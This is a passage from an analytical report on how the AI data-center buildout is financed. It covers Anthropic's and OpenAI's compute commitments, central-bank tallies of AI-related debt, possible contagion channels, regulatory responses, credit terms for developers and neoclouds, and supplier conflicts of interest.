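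Long delivery times also force Anthropic to commit early. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little, and could be unable to pay if it arranged too much. Amodei said it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. This policy is sensible, but Anthropic signed its current Google and Amazon contracts several months later, so we can't judge from his remark how cautious those contracts are.

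Kahn argues that Anthropic could be "badly squeezed" if business conditions change, for example if it has to lower prices. The company concedes much of this in the filing, saying that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow. Third-quarter results give critics some support. Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, while computing costs grew 77 percent.

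Mowshowitz is much less worried, noting that before the share sale Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He thinks Anthropic will need even more computing than it has signed for. Its short-run growth is also favorable, at 47 percent a quarter, which is three times the rate it needs to reach the 2028 projection.

The years from late 2027 to 2030 will be harder. If computing costs stay at 58 percent of revenue, payments of $117 billion a year require about $200 billion of revenue, three times the latest pace. Anthropic has enough cash to cover the payments if revenue reaches that level a year or two late. If revenue never reaches it, Anthropic's suppliers will have to decide whether to insist on the minimum payments or accept less. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom all own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose on their investments if they forced it into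 bankruptcy.

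## Whether the borrowing endangers the financial system

If Oracle or CoreWeave defaulted, its lenders would lose money, but the rest of the financial system could probably keep functioning. A financial crisis starts when many lenders lose money at once, or when losses force other investors to sell and banks to lend less. Whether AI borrowing could cause one depends on who takes the losses in each financing arrangement and how many of them rely on the same few companies.

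### The six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who owes the payments | Who owns the asset | Who loses first if the payments stop | Who stands behind the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion | Meta | A venture of Blue Owl's funds and Meta | The venture's owners | Meta |
| OpenAI's contract with Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle (chips), site developers (buildings) | Oracle | No known guarantor |
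| CoreWeave's August 2026 loan | CoreWeave's customers | CoreWeave's vehicle | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
| Anthropic's TPU racks | Anthropic | Atlas's vehicle | Atlas, then tranche B | Broadcom, for the senior debt |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | OpenAI | SB Energy | Nvidia, for the losses it covers | Nvidia, up to $105 billion |
| Anthropic's total commitments | Anthropic | Cloud companies and other owners | Those suppliers | Broadcom and Google, for some leases |

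Anthropic's total includes the rent on its TPU racks, so those two rows overlap.

In every case, someone pays for buildings or machines because a customer has promised to pay to use them later. There are few such customers. OpenAI's payments support Oracle's contract, the Ohio campus and some of CoreWeave's loans, so an investor who lent to all three would be taking much the same risk three times. Meta is both the tenant at Hyperion and the customer behind CoreWeave's cheapest loans.

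The customers get their money from different sources. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and could keep paying rent if its AI products failed. Anthropic pays out of AI sales. OpenAI pays partly with money from investors, who would be less willing to invest if AI sales disappointed. A fall in AI demand therefore threatens Oracle's lenders much more than Hyperion's.

The promises also vary in length. Anthropic's five-year lease should repay most of the debt on its racks, but Oracle's building leases and CoreWeave's August loan outlast their customers' contracts. Oracle and CoreWeave could therefore lose money even if customers honor their contracts but don't renew them.

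### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, reviews threats to the financial system twice a year. Its November 13, 2026 review was its first close look at how companies finance data centers, according to *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed calls the sector "advanced computing". *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives further definitions.

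| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued in 2026, to October | More than $680 billion | Borrowing for advanced computing; the figure for all of 2023 was $130 billion |
| Debt outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion | Publicly traded debt only, without private loans |
| Share of investment-grade issuance | About 31% | New debt of non-financial companies in 2026; less than 6% in 2023 |
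| Leases not yet begun | More than $1 trillion | Seven large technology companies |
| Contracts and guarantees | More than $2 trillion | Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees of the same seven |
| Bank exposure | Close to $1 trillion | The largest U.S. banks' exposure to companies involved in the buildout |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their leases, contracts and guarantees come to almost four times their ordinary debt, which is about $800 billion.

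The Fed cautions that the two amounts are not directly comparable. The $3 trillion adds up payments over many years without discounting the later ones. At 6 percent interest, $12 billion due in ten years is worth only about $6.7 billion today. The total also counts guarantees at their maximum, including about $28 billion for Meta's guarantee at Hyperion. A company that contracts for electricity or computing also gets something it can use or perhaps resell.

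However, the count stops in the second quarter of 2026. It leaves out Nvidia's August guarantee for the Ohio campus and much of the recent growth in Meta's leases.

The figure for bank exposure covers large technology companies, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, so a loan to Microsoft counts the same as a loan to a small developer with one tenant. Because many of these borrowers have other income, the banks would lose far less than $1 trillion if AI demand fell.

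The Bank of England has published a much lower share for bonds. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed counts more kinds of borrower and compares them with a smaller market. Its figure implies a total market of at most $2.2 trillion, compared with about $3.8 trillion for the Bank of England's, partly because the Fed leaves out bonds sold by banks and other financial companies.

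The Fed's review also included a New York Fed survey of 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms. In September and October, 20 of them (87 percent) named AI as a leading risk over the next 12 to 18 months, up from half of the 20 people surveyed in the spring. The next most common answer, a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, came from 52 percent. The respondents' worries about AI included cyberattacks and falling share prices as well as complex financing, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The survey therefore shows that concern about AI has spread, but not how many respondents were worried about the loans.

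In the speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2026) argued that complex financing is dangerous in itself. Opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors cannot tell who will bear the losses.

Suppose 100 funds lend to companies, and five of them have lent to a data center that fails. Investors will withdraw their money from those five if they know which ones they are, but otherwise they may withdraw from all 100. Funds that never lent to a data center would then have to sell good loans at low prices to repay their investors. Total losses could be many times the loss on the data center.

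### One payment in several totals

Published totals for AI financing often count the same money more than once. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a cloud company $12 billion a year for five years for 1 GW of computing. The cloud company leases a building for the machines at $1.5 billion a year for 15 years. The special purpose vehicle that owns the building borrows $10 billion against that lease, and a chip maker guarantees the loan.

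| Entry | Who reports it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to buy computing | Developer | $60 billion |
| Backlog | Cloud company | $60 billion |
| Lease not yet begun | Cloud company | $22.5 billion |
| Debt | Special purpose vehicle | $10 billion |
| Guarantee | Chip maker | $10 billion |
| Sum | | $162.5 billion |

If the loan carries 6.5 percent interest and runs for 15 years, the vehicle pays its lenders about $1.1 billion a year. For the first five years, that $1.1 billion is part of the rent, which the cloud company pays out of the developer's $12 billion. The same money is therefore counted in the developer's commitment, the cloud company's backlog, the lease and the debt. The chip maker pays only if that money does not arrive.

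The developer and the cloud company have together promised $75 billion, made up of the developer's $60 billion and the $15 billion of rent that the cloud company owes after the developer's contract ends. Adding all the entries gives more than twice that amount.

Each entry is still useful. The debt is the most that the building's lenders can lose, apart from unpaid interest, and the commitment is what the developer has to earn or raise. The $15 billion of later rent is easy to miss, but it may be the cloud company's largest risk because the company has no customer for those years yet.

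On November 18, the European Central Bank (ECB) published its own total, which covered the Fed's seven companies and Anthropic. It put their off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Anthropic's contracts and leases came to roughly $800 billion at about that time, which may explain most of the difference between the two totals, although the central banks also used different methods.

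The $4 trillion total includes promises made by both Anthropic and its suppliers, so some of them overlap. It counts Anthropic's promise to pay Google for computing, and may also count Google's promise to pay rent on the building where that computing takes place. The total is a fair sum of what eight companies have each promised, but lenders and suppliers could not lose that much.

Totals from different dates can also overlap. Moody's counted about $660 billion of leases that had not yet begun as of the end of 2025, and most of those leases are probably also in the Fed's figure of more than $1 trillion.

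### How a fall in demand would spread

The buildout is based on the expectation that AI companies will earn much more than they do now. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that analysts expected earnings per share at large American technology companies to grow about 45 percent a year for three to five years. At that rate, earnings per share would triple in three years and grow more than sixfold in five. Lagarde's examples of what could go wrong include shortages of energy, chips or grid connections, and a cheaper open-source model that forces prices down.

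A fall in prices would hurt AI developers first, because the minimum payments in contracts like Anthropic's would not fall. The developers might respond by raising more money, cutting research or persuading suppliers to accept less.

If a developer defaulted, its guarantors would bear some of the loss. Nvidia's guarantees and Broadcom's promises to Anthropic's lenders total at most about $200 billion. The two companies are very unlikely to pay all of it at once, because most of the guarantees have not yet taken effect and both could recover money from the chips or buildings.

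The ECB expects that if earnings disappointed, debt from the buildout would also gradually move onto hyperscalers' balance sheets and their credit ratings would suffer. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own books to prevent forced sales and rating downgrades at the vehicles. Meta's obligations at Hyperion are set out in its contracts, and its guarantee is capped, so investors can estimate them in advance. But a company might also rescue a vehicle it has no duty to support, so that it can borrow that way again.

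Site owners without a strong guarantor would lose money when their tenants' leases ended. Several will need new tenants or new loans around 2030, as CoreWeave and TeraWulf will. Any estimate of their losses is guesswork, because nobody has yet had to sell a large AI data center in a market with too many of them.

Losses reach lenders after the owners' money is gone. The Fed found that the riskier parts of the debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized businesses) and other private debt funds. Some holdings are known, such as PIMCO's $18 billion of Hyperion bonds and the Anthropic debt that Athene bought. But there is no public figure for how much of the riskier debt each group holds, or how much belongs to the same few investors.

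A life insurer can usually wait for a bond to recover because its customers cannot all withdraw their money at once, but investment funds that let investors withdraw may have to sell. Business development companies were already under pressure in 2026. According to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Fed found that their prices had fallen, that funds were still limiting withdrawals, and that investors were taking out more than they put in. AI lending was not necessarily the cause.

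Banks are exposed partly through their own loans and partly through loans to the funds. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, estimates banks' direct exposure to private credit at around $220 billion, including unused credit lines, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That figure covers all private credit, not just AI loans. It is a matter of conjecture whether losses on AI loans would be large enough to make funds default on their bank loans.

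Falling share prices could spread losses more widely than bad loans, because millions of investors who have never lent to a data center own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Lagarde expects falling share prices and market contagion to be the main ways a shock would reach the euro area, where investors still hold little AI debt.

Hedge funds could make a fall in share prices worse, because many of them invest with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy shares. If the shares lose 10 percent, they are worth $450 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $50 million, so its holdings go from five times its own money to nine times. To get back to five times, it has to sell $200 million of shares and repay debt, and the selling pushes prices down further. The Fed found that hedge fund borrowing was at its highest since records began in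 2013 and that a small number of funds did much of it. There is no public figure for how much of this borrowed money is in AI shares.

The wider economy could suffer even if every bank stayed sound. Barr warned that disappointing returns could reduce investment and make households and businesses spend less. The hyperscalers plan $800 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 2.5 percent of American economic output. If they cut it in half, the direct loss of spending would be a little over 1 percent of output. The effect on the United States would be smaller because part of the money goes to imported chips and foreign sites.

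### How much the banks and funds could absorb

Van Nieuwerburgh's main warning, in a September draft, is that the new financing can make the risks "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe".

Arun warns that lenders cannot know what AI chips are worth as collateral. This matters most for loans that depend on reselling or re-leasing the chips, such as CoreWeave's August loan. It matters less for the senior debt on Anthropic's racks, where Broadcom bears nearly all of that risk, and for Hyperion's bonds, which do not finance chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's point about guarantees is harder to dismiss. A guarantee protects one lender well, but a company that guarantees many customers in the same industry may have to honor all the guarantees at once.

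Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from businesses that existed before the boom, and they could cut spending quickly if AI disappointed. This is the usual reply to worries about the borrowing, and it is a good reason to expect Meta to pay its rent, but it doesn't help lenders who depend mainly on OpenAI or CoreWeave. The argument is also getting weaker, because the large companies' contracts and leases have grown faster than their debt, and they cannot cancel a take-or-pay contract as they could next year's construction.

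A second reply is that banks can absorb the losses. The Fed describes the American banking system as "sound and resilient". If borrowers responsible for 10 percent of the banks' $1 trillion exposure defaulted, and the banks recovered half of that money, the banks would lose $50 billion. If every borrower defaulted and the banks still recovered half, they would lose $500 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks faced more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses and still had more capital than required. In a real crisis, however, the losses on AI loans would come on top of losses on mortgages, credit cards and other business loans.

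Barr shares much of this confidence. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he was less worried about direct losses than about hedge funds having to sell quickly, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. He also noted that the large cloud companies and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. This is a small part of the investors' assets, but the companies that receive it depend on it and will eventually need paying customers to replace it.

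The ECB tested part of the argument in May 2026 by simulating a severe shock to global private credit. Direct losses for euro area institutions were "limited", but the wider effects were larger, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds lost most from falling prices of shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. The result fits Lagarde's view that falling prices would do more damage than defaults. It depends on the severity of the shock the ECB assumed, and it covers private credit in general rather than AI loans alone.

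Comparison with the mortgage crisis also suggests that the direct danger is smaller. The ECB found that American private credit was about as large in dollars as the market for subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) was in 2006. Because the economy has grown since then, private credit is only about half as large relative to the economy as subprime was, the Catalan newspaper Ara reports. Private credit funds also borrow little and raise most of their money for long periods, which makes a sudden run less likely. In 2008, much of the damage came from banks and investment vehicles that had borrowed for days or months to hold mortgages lasting decades.

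AI borrowing shows little sign so far of crowding out other borrowers. Lagarde reported that hyperscalers' bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. But the effects on similar companies' bonds were small and temporary, and government bond yields did not change significantly.

All these replies describe the situation in late 2026, and the debt is growing fast. Borrowers issued $680 billion in about ten months. If they kept up that pace and repaid little, they would add $1.1 trillion in about 16 months, as much as the publicly traded debt outstanding in October. Barr's reassurance that the debt is limited may therefore not hold for long. For now, a fall in share prices is more likely to cause serious damage than defaults on AI loans, and how far the damage spread would depend heavily on hedge funds.

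### Railroads, telecom networks and data centers

Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending of 3.6 percent of American output a year from 2025 to 2032, which would exceed every earlier infrastructure boom in the comparison (canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications). The Fed added up what the large cloud companies have spent and borrowed since 2020, and Barr said the totals had not yet passed those of the telecom companies in the broadband boom that began in 1995.

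These statements are compatible because Van Nieuwerburgh counted all builders and six years of future construction, while Barr counted only large cloud companies and money they had already spent or borrowed. The Fed also expects the pace of investment to pass that of the telecom boom soon. Van Nieuwerburgh's ranking depends on builders completing 183 GW by 2032. If they spent only half the projected amount, the average would be 1.8 percent of output, below the 2.4 percent for railroads.

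The funding has been safer than in the earlier booms, at least until 2026. Many railroads and young telecom companies borrowed heavily before they had enough customers to repay their lenders. The Fed notes that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow kept their borrowing down until 2026. OpenAI and the neoclouds look more like the young telecom companies, because they need outside money to cover their costs or expand.

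In past investment booms, the danger to the financial system depended as much on who held the debt as on the size of the boom. In September 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and its failure set off a banking panic. When telecom companies went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, investors in their shares and bonds lost heavily, but the large American banks survived and the recession was mild. So far, AI debt resembles telecom debt in that bond funds and insurers hold much of the risk. The similarity would weaken if banks lent much more to those funds.

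The assets also differ in how long they last. Railroad tracks and buried fiber lasted for decades, so new owners could buy them cheaply out of bankruptcy and reuse them. Most of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that lasts perhaps four to six years. If demand took ten years to recover, most of today's chips would be worthless by then, though the buildings and power connections could still be useful. But a surplus of chips also clears sooner than a surplus of railroads, which helps lenders and owners.

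### What regulators have proposed

Most proposals concern the financial system in general, and none of the main ones would limit lending to data centers. The ECB wants "macroprudential" rules for investment funds and other non-banks, meaning that regulators would consider what happens if many funds sell at once, as well as whether each fund is safe by itself. To address forced selling, whatever its cause, such rules could require funds to hold more cash or restrict withdrawals at short notice.

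The main question for banks is how much shareholders' money they should have available to absorb losses. The Bank of England's financial policy committee kept its extra buffer requirement at 2 percent, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The committee can lower this buffer in a downturn so that banks keep lending. It also said that linked shocks had become more likely, and pointed to AI, private credit and borrowing by investors.

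In the United States, Barr warned in a June speech that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could give lending a "sugar high" and encourage excessive risk (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). In November he said that banks should keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. The Fed already tests the large banks' exposures in its yearly stress test. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI-driven growth boom to an AI disappointment.

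In her letter, Lagarde focused more on governments. She recommended sound public finances, so that countries could bear higher borrowing costs if AI companies competed with them for money. She also recommended closer links between European capital markets, and said the ECB would continue to monitor AI financing.

Regulators still can't tell from this who holds the debt. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that much AI funding runs through loosely regulated private credit, according to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026). *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* (Vigna, 2026) points out that the Fed's limited view of these lenders is a problem for the banks that lend to them. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, by the finance professor Joao Gomes (2026), makes a similar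 complaint about AI in particular. If large funds and insurers had to report their AI loans, along with the tenants and guarantors behind them, regulators could see how many lenders depend on OpenAI's rent or Nvidia's guarantees. They could then test what a default by either company would do and who would bear the loss.

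## How access to credit shapes the competition for computing

A developer that cannot pay for computing in advance needs someone else to borrow the money, so lenders help decide which companies can train the most capable models. In 2026, lenders supplied enough money for the largest developers to keep growing. But financially weak borrowers paid much more for loans at the end of the year than at the start, and many of the largest loans relied on promises from a few financially strong companies.

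### Epoch AI's case that money is not the limit

In August 2026 Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. Its evidence was Anthropic's buildout, for which lenders committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before the company's sales began to grow rapidly. Of that, $4.5 billion had no guarantor.

Epoch AI expects later deals to be easier. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times its level at the end of 2025, and higher revenue supports larger leases. Each year of rent paid on time also gives lenders a longer payment history to judge, which could bring in institutions that stayed out of the early deals.

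The timing is the strongest part of this argument because it shows that investors were willing to lend against revenue that did not yet exist. But Anthropic is a single, unusually successful case, and studying completed deals leaves out any developers that lenders turned down.

The argument also depends on guarantors, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Broadcom's guarantee on a little over 1 GW of racks could cost it up to $29 billion, and Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. If every gigawatt needed the same support, Broadcom's guarantees would total more than $500 billion, or about 12 years of operating cash flow at its spring 2026 pace. Repayments would keep the outstanding amount below that total, but lenders would probably stop treating Broadcom's guarantee as safe long before it had backed 20 GW, and other guarantors would be needed.

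### Harder terms in autumn 2026

If a lack of money were limiting construction, some projects with a tenant, a site and chips on order would be unable to borrow at an interest rate their rent could cover. Several deals that autumn came closer to failing in this way than Anthropic's had.

Two former executives of the investment firm Brookfield founded the cloud start-up **Volta** in 2026. In August it announced a $10 billion deal to supply computing from Tydal, a site in Norway. WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Volta called its customer only an "AI Lab" and that Bloomberg's sources identified the customer as Anthropic.

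Volta's customer has signed for six years. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volta has leased the building for 16 years from Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, and cannot leave before year ten. If the rent is the same each year, Volta will owe about $1.2 billion for the four years after its customer's contract ends.

JPMorgan began approaching lenders about a $5 billion loan package for Volta in August. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported in mid-October that the lenders were skittish and that the terms included high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating. A rough calculation shows how high a rate the project could bear, if all $5 billion is for Tydal:

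- **Income:** The customer pays about $1.67 billion a year.
- **Running costs:** Rent takes $0.29 billion and electricity about $0.09 billion, at the price used earlier for Oracle. That leaves $1.28 billion before staff and repairs.
- **Repayment at 10 percent:** Repaying the debt in equal installments over six years takes $1.15 billion a year.
- **Highest affordable rate:** At just under 14 percent, repayment would take the whole $1.28 billion.

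High interest rates would therefore take most of Volta's profit before they stopped the project. Lenders may worry more about whether it opens on time, since Volta is a weak borrower that depends on another, Bitdeer, to finish the building. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* reports that Bitdeer still needed to spend about $500 million on the campus and planned to borrow more. At the end of March, Bitdeer had $298 million of cash against $1.9 billion of debt, and it had lost $160 million in three months.

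CleanSpark, which also began as a bitcoin miner, is developing a site for Meta in Sandersville, Georgia. Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* describes a 20-year lease worth about $6.6 billion, with the first space due in late 2027. In September, CleanSpark (2026) announced a sale of $2.276 billion of bonds secured by its assets. The Information took the "big concessions" CleanSpark had to make as a sign that bond markets were getting tougher for lower-rated companies.

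Investors placed about $10 billion of orders for CleanSpark's five-year bonds, more than four times the amount on sale, according to Eastmoney's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). The bonds sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 8.25 percent.

CleanSpark will have to borrow again to repay most of the debt when the bonds come due in 2031, though it will still have 16 years of rent to collect from Meta. By then it will have collected at most about four years of rent, or $1.3 billion, and paid roughly $0.9 billion in interest.

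Strong orders from lenders also lowered the interest rate on **CoreWeave**'s $4.35 billion loan tied to its Meta contract. On November 30, its banks were offering lenders 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). The loan closed a few days later at 3 points over the benchmark.

Other projects were still looking for lenders, including ZanKore's in Indonesia and TeraWulf's Kentucky site for Anthropic. Faisal calls TeraWulf's planned bond sale the first big debt deal tied to Anthropic since Anthropic's share sale. The bond sale will therefore show whether the cash Anthropic raised has made lenders more comfortable with it as a tenant.

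So far, these cases support a narrower version of Epoch AI's conclusion. Credit became more expensive, but investors still competed to lend to projects where Meta would pay the rent. Financing is in doubt for projects whose developer or cloud company is financially weak, even if the final customer is strong.

### Who can borrow, and at what price

| Borrower | Whose payments or promise lenders mainly rely on | Interest rate or yield | Date |
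|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, in its own name | Meta | About 5.4% | October 2025 |
| Hyperion's vehicle | Meta | 6.58% | October 2025 |
| Oracle, ten-year bonds | Oracle | About 6.5% | July 2026 |
| Vehicle for Anthropic's racks, tranche A2 | Broadcom, behind Anthropic | 5.75% | June 2026 |
| Vehicle for Anthropic's racks, tranche B | Anthropic alone | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| SpaceX's chip lease | SpaceX | 8.28% | December 2026 |
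| CleanSpark | Meta, once the site opens | 8.25% | September 2026 |
| CoreWeave's vehicle | Meta, if CoreWeave delivers | About 7.6%, as first offered | December 2026 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | CoreWeave | About 16% | December 2026 |

The rates come from different months and from loans of different lengths, so small gaps mean little, but the overall ranking is clear. Hyperscalers borrow most cheaply, and a developer with a guarantor can borrow at close to their rates. A neocloud pays moderate rates when it borrows against a hyperscaler's contract and very high rates when it borrows with only its own promise to repay.

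Meta's support can also make lenders compete for a deal. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee at Hyperion with fueling a "heated bidding war". Meta's involvement helped CleanSpark less, because CleanSpark's lenders have to trust a small company to finish the building.

The gap between strong and weak borrowers widened during 2026. Earlier in the year CoreWeave sold $1 billion of unsecured bonds due in 2031 at 9.75 percent, according to Particle News' *CoreWeave Extends AI Footprint With Anthropic Deal, $1 Billion Debt Raise*. By December its bonds due in 2032 yielded more than six points above that rate. The margin over the benchmark on its Meta-backed loans rose by only 0.75 points between March and December.

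Interest is only a modest part of the cost of computing, however. The chips and servers for 1 GW cost about $28 billion. A borrower repaying that over five years would owe $6.6 billion a year at 5.75 percent interest, $7.1 billion at 8.5 percent and $8.6 billion at 16 percent. The increase from 5.75 to 8.5 percent equals about 4 percent of a $12 billion annual rent. A developer with slightly more efficient models could make up that difference, but could not make up for being unable to borrow at all.

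That is the more common problem for small developers. The venture capital firm a16z, which invested in Volta, argues that most start-ups have no balance sheet a lender would accept, so they pay more for less flexible computing and wait longer for it. *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (钟, 2026) quotes a16z as saying that Volta is building a new cloud for small technology companies. As an investor, a16z has an interest in this account, but Volta's first large deal supports it. The reported customer is Anthropic rather than a small company, and a lender would find it much harder to approve $5 billion for a site whose customers were start-ups.

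A company without a strong credit rating can also get computing by paying upfront. Cape Fear Advisors found that IREN's recent customers prepaid 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the chips, while Microsoft prepaid about a third. A start-up that has just raised money can prepay, but doing so uses up cash that a better-rated competitor can spend on research.

### What suppliers get for their support

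Suppliers that help a developer get computing can earn money in several ways. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the $8 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic by late 2024 was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. Anthropic has since promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

Grogan argues that suppliers that invest in a developer stop caring whether it wastes computing. Suppose a supplier owns 15 percent of a developer and earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. If the developer spends a dollar on computing it does not need, the supplier loses 15 cents as a shareholder and gains 30 cents as a seller. A chip maker with a 75 percent margin would gain more.

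This is a real conflict of interest, but Grogan goes too far in concluding that it removes all discipline. The developer's founders and other shareholders lose from the waste and gain nothing from the sale. At Anthropic, those shareholders have included the general public since November 2026.

Chip makers can combine the same benefits in one deal. Nvidia agreed to rent computing from IREN for five years, for its own research, at about $18.5 million per megawatt a year, about twice what Microsoft pays IREN. Alongside the contract, Nvidia received rights over up to 30 million IREN shares, which IREN values at $793 million in its filings. IREN bought $1.6 billion of Dell systems to serve the contract, so part of Nvidia's rent pays for the Nvidia chips in them.

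Nvidia's promises to rent neoclouds' unsold capacity totaled $36 billion in July. These promises leave the neoclouds more freedom because, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, they can stop supplying Nvidia and sell to customers who pay more. Google and Broadcom, by contrast, can take over leases on buildings or racks if Fluidstack or Anthropic defaults, which could give them scarce capacity just as a developer loses it.

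These deals can be hard for outsiders to judge. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned in June 2026 that their terms are often poorly disclosed and that companies might pledge the same asset more than once, Quartz (2026) reported.

### Whether this locks developers in

A developer can find it hard to leave a supplier because it owes minimum payments, its software runs on that supplier's chips, or its building depends on the supplier's guarantee. All three apply to some degree to Anthropic's dealings with Google. Nvidia's guarantee ties OpenAI's Ohio campus to Nvidia's chips.

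Large developers have used the competition among suppliers to spread their business across several of them. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and it gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Anthropic rents Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. Its largest disclosed commitment to one supplier, $161.2 billion to Broadcom, is 18 percent of its total commitments. But Broadcom and Google develop the TPU together, and adding Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google raises the share to 31 percent.

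Anthropic and OpenAI owe their suppliers a great deal of money, but neither depends on a single supplier. A smaller developer with a single backer would have much less bargaining power.

In January 2025, when these ties were simpler, the staff of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

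The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for developers to switch, restrict other companies' access to computing and talent, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers' technology and business. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

Regulators mostly left these partnerships alone in the months that followed. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. The same month, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the U.S. Department of Justice dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies and asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

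Those decisions came before suppliers began guaranteeing tens of billions of dollars of developers' rent. In a merger review, regulators ask whether one company controls another, but a guarantor can influence a developer's choice of chips without owning any of its shares. The FTC staff's concern about switching costs applies better to these guarantees.

### Renting from a rival

Some of Anthropic's suppliers compete with it, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models. According to Nordic Property News, Anthropic was also in talks to rent capacity from Meta.

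SpaceX rents computing to both Anthropic and Google. The contracts run until 2029, but after an initial period either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays about $5.27 an hour per chip and Google $11.46. The bank HSBC estimates that the two deals cost $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, more than five-year contracts usually cost.

The right to leave its contracts with SpaceX is valuable to Anthropic if its sales fall short, but SpaceX has the same right. These contracts could make up about a third of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year to September 2028. Finding that much computing elsewhere in 90 days would be very hard during a shortage, and a new site takes years to build.

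SpaceX would give notice mainly if it needed the machines for its own models or if another customer would pay more. The gap between Anthropic's price and Google's suggests that a higher offer could matter, unless the gap only reflects different chips. SpaceX could also threaten to give notice when asking for a higher rent.

However, SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it carried out the threat. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments come to $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's computing and AI division earned from all customers in the September quarter. SpaceX will also owe rent on the chips it has agreed to lease, whether or not it has customers for them. While the computing shortage lasts, both companies would lose heavily if the deal ended suddenly. If computing became plentiful, Anthropic could leave easily and SpaceX would struggle to replace it.

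### The investment race

The BIS's annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026), suggests that one reason companies keep building as credit gets more expensive is that they expect only a few of them to dominate the market. Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models this idea.

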